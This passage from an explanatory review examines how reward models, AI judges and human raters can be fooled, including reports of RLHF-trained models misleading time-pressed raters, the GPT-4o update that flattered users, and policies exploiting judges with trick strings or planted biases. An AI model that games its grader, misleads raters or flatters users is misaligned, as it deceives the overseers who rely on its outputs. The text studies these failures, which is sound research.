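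The reward models did worse on correctness, and in different ways. When the edit inserted a false assumption into the reasoning, the Qwen model cut many scores from near 1 to near 0 but left many others almost unchanged. The Skywork model penalized these edits less overall. When the edit attached an unrelated question, the Skywork model typically lowered the score by about 0.8, while the Qwen model mostly kept it high. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that such models detect fluency rather than check logic. But a model that heavily penalizes many inserted errors is doing more than detecting fluency, even if it doesn't catch them reliably.

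*EST-PRM* (2026) reports that process reward models also respond to structural edits that leave a solution correct, such as reordering independent steps, and that each model has its own main weakness.

Scores from reward models for general conversation also depend on the question. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested released reward models and judges on answers that people had rated for helpfulness. The models and judges scored each answer under its own question and under four random questions from the same data. Answers scored higher under their own question between 86% and 99% of the time, depending on the model. Model size made no clear difference, since reward models with 0.6 billion and 72 billion parameters both reached 99%.

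A random question is usually about a different topic, so a reward model could catch most mismatches by checking only the topic. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski therefore also had a language model write related questions that asked for something else. Across seven reward models, swapping in a random question lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, and swapping in a related one lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6. The smaller but still large penalty for related questions suggests that the models respond to what the question asks for as well as to its topic.

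They also replaced every question with one generic instruction. The correlation across questions between the models' average scores and people's average ratings fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. Without the questions, the models' scores gave little indication of which questions had received good answers.

This helps explain why deleting the question did so little harm in mathematics. Best-of-N selection and Bradley-Terry training both compare only answers to the same question. The question matters far more when a developer uses a reward model to filter a large collection of answers to different questions.

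A reward model can also respond to parts of the prompt that should not affect the score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and scored the same answer under both versions. Skywork-Reward-V2, a leading reward model, gave systematically higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white or male person.

### What a reward model memorizes

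Altering inputs reveals what a finished reward model responds to, but not how training produced the response. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with a measure called counterfactual memorization. It compares how well a reward model predicts a person's choice when that choice was in its training data and when it wasn't:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

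Here y⁺ is the answer the person chose, y⁻ is the one they rejected, and P is the probability the reward model gives to the person's choice. If P averages 0.95 with the pair in training and 0.93 without it, CM is 0.02, and the model learned enough from other pairs to predict the choice. If P averages 0.90 and 0.30, CM is 0.60. The model then gets this pair right mainly by memorizing it, because what it learned from other pairs favors the rejected answer.

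Verhoeven and colleagues estimated the two averages by training the same reward model on 25 subsets of the data. Each pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from five. They kept all of each person's choices together, so a model never trained on other choices by the people it was tested on.

Verhoeven and colleagues used two collections of conversations in which people chose between answers. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people, with answers from 21 language models. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, with all answers written by a single Llama model. They then labeled each answer with 84 features, such as its length, politeness and emotional tone, and looked for those that predicted memorization.

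The reward models relied more on memorization for obvious cases than for difficult ones, roughly the reverse of what a sensible learner would do. The more strongly a person had preferred one answer, the better the models did on that pair after training on it, but their performance on similar pairs they hadn't seen barely improved. Verhoeven and colleagues think this happens because a model can easily reduce its training loss by widening the gap between the scores of answers it already ranks correctly. In PRISM, the training formula set a larger target gap for pairs with stronger preferences, which may account for part of the effect. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the formula did not do this.

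In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the language models' names, but they could detect each one's style. They learned to favor the styles of models that people usually preferred, and memorized the cases where someone had chosen a less popular model's answer.

On new pairs of answers, the reward models tended to favor the longer and more complex answer, and the one that did what the user asked. They had to memorize the pairs in which someone had preferred a short answer or a refusal. In some of the most heavily memorized pairs in PRISM, the chosen answer was a single word.

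This suggests how a shortcut can survive training data that contradicts it. A model can store the exceptions one by one, which lowers its training loss, and still apply the shortcut to every new answer. Adding a few counterexamples may therefore do less than a developer expects. Lamparth and colleagues note that some of the link between length and reward reflects real information, so the preference for length isn't wholly mistaken. But a preference for longer answers that is right on average will still fail on questions that need a one-word answer.

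The reward models had only 1 billion parameters. A reduced version of the experiment with 3 billion parameters gave the same pattern, but the strongest reward models are many times larger. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs peaked after one. A developer who stopped earlier would probably see less memorization. The performance estimates for each held-out pair are noisy because they come from only five models. The labels record what people preferred, which may differ from what was correct. The features are associated with memorization, but researchers would have to change them and retrain the models to show that they cause it.

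### Training against surface changes

If a model can memorize exceptions, a developer might do better to reduce the influence of the examples that teach the shortcut. DynaCF, the method from Liu and colleagues that edits the surface of preferred answers, does this during training. It gives each pair a sensitivity, s, which is the average change that the edits cause in the reward model's margin, plus a penalty for each edit that reverses the preference. It then multiplies the pair's usual Bradley-Terry loss by a weight:

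$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

A pair with a sensitivity of 0.3 keeps 70% of its influence, and one with a sensitivity of 0.9 or more keeps 10%. The model never trains on the edited answers, which are used only to identify the pairs it currently scores by their surface features.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with and without this weighting and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that separates style from content. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each correct and incorrect answer in the benchmark comes in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the less elaborate one in the hard comparisons, while the styles match in the normal ones. The content is the same throughout, so a grader that ignored style would score equally well on all three kinds of comparison.

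| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 8B, ordinary training | 90.3% | 76.6% | 49.8% |
| Qwen 8B, DynaCF | 90.4% | 78.0% | 54.4% |

DynaCF raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 8.7 points for the smaller model and 4.6 for the larger one, with almost no loss on the easy ones. But the smaller model had started below the 50% that guessing would score, and the gain left it no better than guessing. It still scored 41 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones, so most of its dependence on style remained.

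Results improved steadily as Liu and colleagues updated the sensitivities more often. When they calculated them only once, before training, the smaller model got just 38.5% of the hard comparisons right, which was worse than with no weighting at all. At that point the model hasn't yet learned a shortcut, so its sensitivities can't show which examples will teach it one. The method also edits only the preferred answer, so it can miss a shortcut that depends on the rejected one.

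*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) trains a reward model to suppress cues that have nothing to do with the question. The resulting model's scores did not depend on length when the content stayed the same, and they depended more on whether an answer kept to the topic.

### Larger graders and graders that reason

Among small graders, greater size clearly helps reduce reliance on shortcuts. With ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the 4-billion-parameter one trained with DynaCF. Beyond that, size alone seems to add less. *Think Twice* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model scored 95.1% on RewardBench, a standard test, but only 70.9% on RM-Bench. Two smaller reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict scored 83.9% (32 billion parameters) and 85.9% (14 billion) on RM-Bench.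 The models also differed in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap.

*RMGAP* (2026), which tests whether graders can adapt to different people's preferences, also found little benefit from size. A judge with 235 billion parameters beat one with 7 billion by only three percentage points, and did no better than an 8-billion-parameter reward model that returns a single score.

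A high score on a standard test is weak evidence that a grader has stopped using shortcuts, because the test may reward them. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer is labeled correct. Length and formatting predicted the label in one part of the benchmark. In the safety part, an apologetic refusal predicted it perfectly wherever one appeared.

A fairer test of reasoning compares current judges that reason with current ones that don't. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 graders, including GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. Jev came within three points of GPT-6 Astra on tasks where a judge could read the verdict directly from the text, such as checking an answer against supplied evidence. It trailed by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code,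 mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the verdict. It trailed by 13.5 points on RM-Bench comparisons in which the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

Some of that last gap probably comes from the mathematics and code in RM-Bench, where Jev would be behind in any style. But style also affected Jev directly. Its accuracy was 8.8 points lower when the wrong answer was more elaborate than when the styles matched. Its confidence also predicted its mistakes less well, so a developer who sent only its uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge would miss more mistakes.

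In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested how judges have changed since 2024. They gave pairs of answers to eight models of Jev's type, two language-model judges from 2024, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They then added a cue that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the original prompt again.

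The order of the answers now has little effect on judges' verdicts. Swapping it changed 37% and 21% of verdicts by the 2024 judges, but at most 6% by the 2026 judges. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five newer judges penalized it, even when the padded answer was better. Several of the reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had also overcorrected for length.

The newer judges still had other weaknesses, reacting as strongly as before to an emotional tone and invented citations. On questions with a definite answer, the added cues lowered the accuracy of the five 2026 judges from 94–98% to 77–84%. GPT-4o, from 2024, fell from 99% to 87%.

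These figures don't quite measure correctness, because for those questions both answers in a pair were correct and the better one was only clearer. An angry or tearful rewrite may therefore have made it worse, and distrusting an invented citation may also be good judgment. In a separate test, Lukassen and colleagues broke the reasoning in the better answer, and the typical model of Jev's type lowered that answer's probability by 0.83. Even judges that write nothing can therefore respond strongly to faulty reasoning when a sound alternative is beside it.

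The study also compares three judges that share a base model. Qwen3.8-27B writes a short explanation before its verdict, while Perplexity Decider and Clef are versions of the same model that developers retrained to return only probabilities. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen changed 6% of its verdicts, Perplexity Decider 26% and Clef 27%. Writing an explanation may have protected Qwen, but the retraining could also have introduced the weakness, and the experiment can't separate these two causes.

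Some judges changed their verdicts more often than others, but they tended to do so on the same prompts. How easily a prompt swayed the models of Jev's type correlated at 0.95 with how easily it swayed the 2026 language-model judges. A developer who adds a second judge to catch the first one's mistakes may therefore gain much less protection than if the two judges made mistakes independently.

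## Are human raters any harder to mislead?

When several AI judges make the same mistakes, developers can ask people instead. They already use careful human judgments as the gold labels for automated graders. But most human ratings come from people working quickly, who may also judge an answer by its length, tone or apparent evidence. A policy could then learn to mislead them much as it misleads a reward model.

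The best-known evidence that this happens comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually through a reward model. Other researchers later found serious problems with the experiment's training, and the dispute helps explain what a rater needs to judge well.

### An experiment with 45 raters

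Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

For the reading task, they trained one model against a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments. They trained another against a general reward model, which had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests. This imitated the raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as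 high as the correlation between raters (0.63). True correctness correlated less strongly with the raters' verdicts (0.49).

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then judged the reading answers. They could read the passage and had three minutes for each question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Each task had 250 questions, and the raters didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training. They earned more for correct judgments.

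| Training reward | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that the two rates were comparable. In the reading task, raters accepted about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers to these questions, even though "not sure" counted as a rejection. Flipping a coin would have led them to accept half.

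The raters were no less careful after the model was trained, but its errors were harder to find. They spent the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, the model's argument for a wrong answer might contradict itself or quote something irrelevant. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing.

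Wrong programs from the untrained model usually failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. One passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so raters had to rely more on testing.

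Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true labels and had people judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the models became persuasive because of what the reward measured, and that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect.

They then tried to catch the misleading answers with a probe of the model's activations. The probe did little better than chance on the models in this experiment, though the same kind had almost perfectly identified flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared in the prompt.

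### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. With the general reward model, they reproduced the reading result, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But they found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The model had already chosen B in 88.5% of cases before reinforcement learning.

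The reason was in the code. Neither reward model received the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument. The policy received the story, but the code cut it to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that 86% to 88% did not. GPT-4o could answer at least 92% of the questions from the full stories, so it was a reasonable judge.

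In this setup, the policy could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it. The policy could still raise its reward by writing better-sounding arguments. Chandna and colleagues consider these faults bugs that a developer would normally fix, which would mean the experiment didn't show what ordinary training does.

They repeated the training with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared.

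Since they had made several changes at once, they ran another test that kept the newer model and the reasoning but withheld the story from the reward model again and shortened it for the policy. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full story accounted for most of the improvement. But the reward hacking did not return, so the missing story can't fully explain the original result, although Chandna and colleagues' summary attributes the hacking entirely to missing information. The older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed, and they didn't test these separately.

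The answer also depends on what counts as reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues use the term for cases where reward rises while accuracy falls. Under the usual, broader definition, a policy may also be reward hacking if its reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance.

They didn't repeat the study with human raters, so nobody knows whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers any easier to reject. They also didn't retrain a model against the task-specific reward model or repeat the programming training. They found that the code for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged the dense programs that the raters found hard to read.

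Chandna and colleagues report a reply from the original researchers, who defended the limits as a realistic part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article, so a reward model without the article was meant to imitate such people. The researchers added that common training software also shortens long texts, and that whether a behavior counts as unintended is a matter of degree. A table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't discuss the omission or mention that the policy's passages were shortened.

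The defense is stronger for programming than for reading. In the programming task, the two-test reward closely matched what the raters did. In the reading task, the raters could look up at least some of the evidence in the passage, while the reward model could look up none of it. The measurements of the raters are still valid, since real people accepted more wrong answers after training. But the experiment is weaker evidence that a developer would get the same result after giving the policy and the reward model the information they needed.

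### What the grader can see

The reward model without the story shows a limit that applies to any grader, human or automated. Let v be everything the grader sees, and let p(v) be the probability that the answer is correct given v. The highest accuracy that any grader can reach is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(p(v),\,1-p(v)\big)\big]$$

where 𝔼 means the average over all the cases. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, and that a convincing argument accompanies 60% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If the argument is the only clue, the best a grader can do is to accept the convincing answers, which gives an accuracy of 60%. Once the policy has learned to make every argument convincing, the limit falls to 50%. A more intelligent grader might get closer to the limit, but it couldn't exceed it. Without the evidence, even a grader capable of understanding the task can only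 match patterns.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies this problem mathematically for human raters who see only part of what an AI system does. It identifies two ways training on their feedback can go wrong. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its work look better than it is, for example by hiding an error message. In overjustification, it sacrifices some quality to make its good work more visible to the rater.

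Citations are a practical example, because a grader has to open the source to know whether it supports the claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how researchers and four language-model judges chose between AI-written answers to scientific questions. The researchers could consult the cited sources, but the judges had only the text of the answers.

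Both groups preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but the judges' preference was much stronger. An increase of one standard deviation in the diversity of an answer's citations, relative to its rival's, raised its chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with the researchers and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. The same increase in the number of citations lowered its chance by 3.5 points with the researchers and had no consistent effect with the judges. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, the researchers also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

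These results fit the idea that a grader without the sources relies more on how well researched an answer looks. But they don't prove that the researchers opened the sources, because anyone can spot a citation missing from the reference list without reading the cited work.

Access to a source is also not enough if raters don't use it. *Search Arena* (2025) analyzed votes by members of the public on answers from AI models that search the web. It found that irrelevant citations predicted that an answer would win almost as strongly as citations that supported its claims.

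How raters receive evidence also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The workers could search the web, and in some versions of the task they also saw material from an AI fact-checker, which searched for evidence, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict.

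The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence. Workers without help judged 69.3% of them correctly. Workers who saw the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations judged 73.3% correctly, and the gain came mainly from sentences where its verdict was right. When its verdict was wrong, they did about as well as workers without help (64.0% and 61.5%).

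Workers who also saw the reasoning and the verdict did even better on sentences the fact-checker got right, reaching up to 86% accuracy, compared with 71.3% without help. But they did significantly worse than workers without help on the sentences it got wrong, so their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve. The evidence helped them judge the sentences, but seeing the verdict made them more likely to defer to the fact-checker.

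### Three minutes for a long passage

The raters in the reading task had the whole passage, so missing information can't explain their mistakes, but they didn't have time to read it. A passage of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,800 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In three minutes, a rater could read about a fifth of it or skim for a few phrases that the argument mentioned.

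Before the training, the raters were already wrong 41% to 43% of the time, close to the 50% that guessing between the two possible answers would have produced. They had little ability to check the answers even before the training made them easier to mislead. Lack of time seems to have been a serious problem. The gold labels for the same questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that many readers could find the right answer if they had long enough.

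An older study found a similar weakness in judgments of factual accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) to mark the errors. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive.

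Ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68). This doesn't show that assertiveness caused the high ratings, since better answers may also sound more confident. The errors that the crowdworkers missed are stronger evidence of a bias, because the researchers could compare the crowdworkers' annotations with their own labels. But the researchers also designed the study, so their labels weren't fully independent.

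Hosking and colleagues also showed raters answers that a model had written for a different prompt, similar to the experiments that give a reward model a solution with the wrong question attached. The raters almost always noticed that something was wrong and gave these answers lower scores. But they also marked them as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge whether the statements were true regardless of the prompt. Their low opinion of an answer seems to have affected their judgment of qualities that hadn't changed.

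Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters rely on superficial features because facts take more effort to check. Raters agreed less about factual errors than about whether a model had refused to answer, which they could see at a glance. But neither this study nor the one by Wen and colleagues varied the time available. A direct test would have similar groups of raters judge the same answers with three minutes, fifteen minutes or no time limit. Without such a test, it is hard to know how much of the problem a developer could solve by paying for more time.

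### What expertise adds

Raters with enough time and all the evidence may still not know enough to judge an answer, for example when it gives medical advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians sort AI-written answers to patients' questions by accuracy, then showed members of the public a mixture of these and doctors' answers. The participants rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow the advice.

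The AI answers in that study came from an early language model. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used three models from 2025, including ChatGPT-5, and had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same answers to 30 medical questions. The laypeople rated nearly all the answers favorably and made little distinction between them. However, the physicians rated accuracy and possible harm, while the laypeople rated qualities such as trustworthiness and ease of understanding. The study therefore doesn't measure how many medical errors the laypeople would have found if they had looked.

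A larger comparison uses researchers' votes on SciArena, a website where people compare AI-written answers to questions about scientific literature. For *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, and gave them an hour's training. They then estimated how different features affected the votes, as the Search Arena study had done for the general public.

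| Feature of the answer | Effect on votes by the public (Search Arena) | Effect on votes by researchers (SciArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Citations that don't support the claim | +0.27 (irrelevant ones) | −0.154 (irrelevant or contradicting ones) |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Length | +0.33 | +0.141 |

Unlike the public, the researchers penalized bad citations. Length still influenced them, but less than half as much. Expertise probably explains part of the difference, but SciArena also removed distracting formatting from the answers and trained its raters, who may have cared more about the sources because they were asking about their own fields. An AI model, o4-mini, decided which citations supported the SciArena answers, and any mistakes it made would affect the estimates.

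Two researchers from closely related fields agreed 82% of the time when they judged the same pair of answers, while the best AI judge agreed with the researchers' votes only 65.1% of the time. However, two experts can agree on an answer and both be wrong.

Expertise doesn't make a rater reliable at finding errors either. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in the output of an AI system that evaluates teaching videos, then had experts review it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. They also seldom acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own ratings after seeing an incorrect output, not much more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct one.

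Human raters' expertise must also match the question. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) asked experts to reconsider cases where they had disagreed with an AI judge about a research report. Those working outside their exact specialty were more willing to adopt the AI's answer. This makes the human check less independent where the expert knows least, which would be a serious weakness if the AI's explanation were persuasive and wrong. Adopting the AI's answer can still be sensible, because the AI may have noticed a detail that the expert missed. The study covered only 20 questions, chosen because the disagreements were large.

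People can also improve with practice. In the Google DeepMind study, the workers judged 75.1% of all the sentences correctly at first and 82.7% in a later round. Practice is the most likely reason, although the mix of workers may also have changed between rounds. By then, seeing the fact-checker's evidence no longer measurably improved their accuracy, and seeing its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

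Even the practiced workers did worse overall than the AI fact-checker, which judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. But the workers and the fact-checker made different mistakes. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of workers without help was right 71.3% of the time. When Jain and colleagues used the workers' votes for those sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when the workers could see the fact-checker's evidence.

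So a human rater can be useful without being better than the AI grader, as long as the two don't fail on the same answers. Adding a person may help more than adding another AI judge that shares the first one's weaknesses. But the sentences in this study came from ordinary Gemini answers. Jain and colleagues didn't train a model to get false sentences past both the workers and the fact-checker, and such training might produce errors that neither would catch.

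### When users supply the reward

Paid raters are at least told to look for errors, while users who click a thumbs-up button usually mean only that they liked the answer. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, using training that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

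OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favor agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

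The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those that OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it began to withdraw within days.

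More time to read each answer might not have helped the users much, because the information they lacked didn't exist yet when they gave their ratings. Someone asking for advice about a quarrel can tell at once whether the reply is pleasant, but may not find out for weeks whether the advice was good. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

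Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products. Their criticism concerns training on the judgments of paid raters, who can receive instructions, evidence and time to check an answer. OpenAI's expert testers, a small example of what such raters can add, noticed a problem that the automated evaluations and the user trial had both missed. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over such concerns, even when users' ratings are good.

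## What happens when a model is trained against a grader that makes mistakes

Experiments smaller than OpenAI's GPT-4o update can isolate the effect of a flawed grader, because the researchers know the right answer to every question and can compare it with the grader's verdict throughout training. In these experiments, the grader nearly always approves more of the model's answers as training goes on, but the share that are correct often rises for a while and then falls, and sometimes never improves.

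### How training finds the errors

Training reinforces any answer that scores above average, so a wrong answer that the grader accepts is reinforced as much as a right one. The policy then produces more answers of that kind, and their share keeps growing as the grader accepts them.

Suppose 40% of a policy's answers are correct at the start, and the grader accepts 90% of these. Another 55% are ordinary wrong answers, of which it accepts 20%, and the remaining 5% are convincing wrong answers, of which it accepts 95%. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

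| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Convincing wrong | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 55% | 5% | 52% |
| 4 | 86% | 0.3% | 13% | 90% |
| 40 | 48% | 0% | 52% | 93% |
| 80 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 95% |

Accuracy peaks in round 4, when the ordinary wrong answers have almost gone. After that, nearly all the answers are either correct or convincingly wrong, and the grader accepts the convincing wrong ones slightly more often than the correct ones, so accuracy falls. The grader never changes, but its false positive rate climbs from 26% to 93% in four rounds, because nearly all the policy's remaining mistakes are ones the grader misses.

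*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a rule for when accuracy rises. With p as the share of wrong answers, it gives the rate of change as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\frac{\eta\,J}{\sigma(p)}\,\big[p\,(1-p)\big]^2$$

Here t is training time, η is the learning rate, and σ(p) is the standard deviation of the rewards. J is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts minus its false positive rate (FPR). Everything except J is positive, so wrong answers decline as long as the grader accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) also uses J to measure how much a grader's errors weaken the training signal. In the example, J starts at 0.64, so the signal is weaker but training still reduces wrong answers. By round 4, J is slightly negative and accuracy starts to fall.

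Training can reinforce a pattern that fools the grader only if the policy produces that pattern. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) defines a pattern's exposure as how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. The paper's judges compared answers with a reference answer, yet some would accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. With 256 answers per training step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times per step. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 6.1 times, so the policy should exploit it first.

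This prediction held in all 12 main runs in which the policy exploited the judge, but the pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of them. The more accurate of two related judges was also the more vulnerable. It agreed with the right labels 97.9% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the model it came from, but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one.

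Difficulty mattered because the algorithm scores each answer against its group. When the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets an adjustment of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

If the judge accepts only one of eight answers, that answer gets about +2.5, whereas if it accepts six, each gets about +0.5. On hard problems, a trick that fools the judge is often the only accepted answer in its group, so training reinforces it strongly. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation on problems that the policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and none on problems it had solved five to seven times. Developers are most likely to need a judge on hard problems, where they can't easily check the answers themselves.

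The researchers had to plant the patterns in the policy's earlier training because the policy almost never produced them naturally. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers matched any of the 14 patterns. Without planting, nothing happened within 300 training steps. Bizarre strings may therefore be a minor danger for a policy that never writes them, but policies write fluent wrong answers without any planting.

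Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in the judge instead. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise, and tracked when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model began to exploit the bonus. In instruction-following tasks, the model began exploiting the favored words, which were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, around step 116, and self-praise, which was more common in bad answers, around step 478.

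The order was similar in all six runs where the policy exploited the bias. In two other runs the policy never exploited it, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature. Six runs is a small sample, but the result is a problem for pattern-matching graders, because the features they rely on seem to be the ones a policy learns to exploit first.

### Curves from 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured this rise and fall for reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't afford as many human ratings as they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score for the policy's answers, which they treated as the true quality.

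They found one curve for best-of-N selection and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

R is the gain in true quality over the starting policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities of the optimized policy, π, have moved from those of the starting policy, π_init. The divergence is 0 when the probabilities are identical, and d is its square root. The researchers fitted α and β to the data. A larger α means quality rises faster at first, and a larger β means further optimization erodes the gain sooner.

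For best-of-N, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and would fall back to its starting level at d = 4, or the best of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

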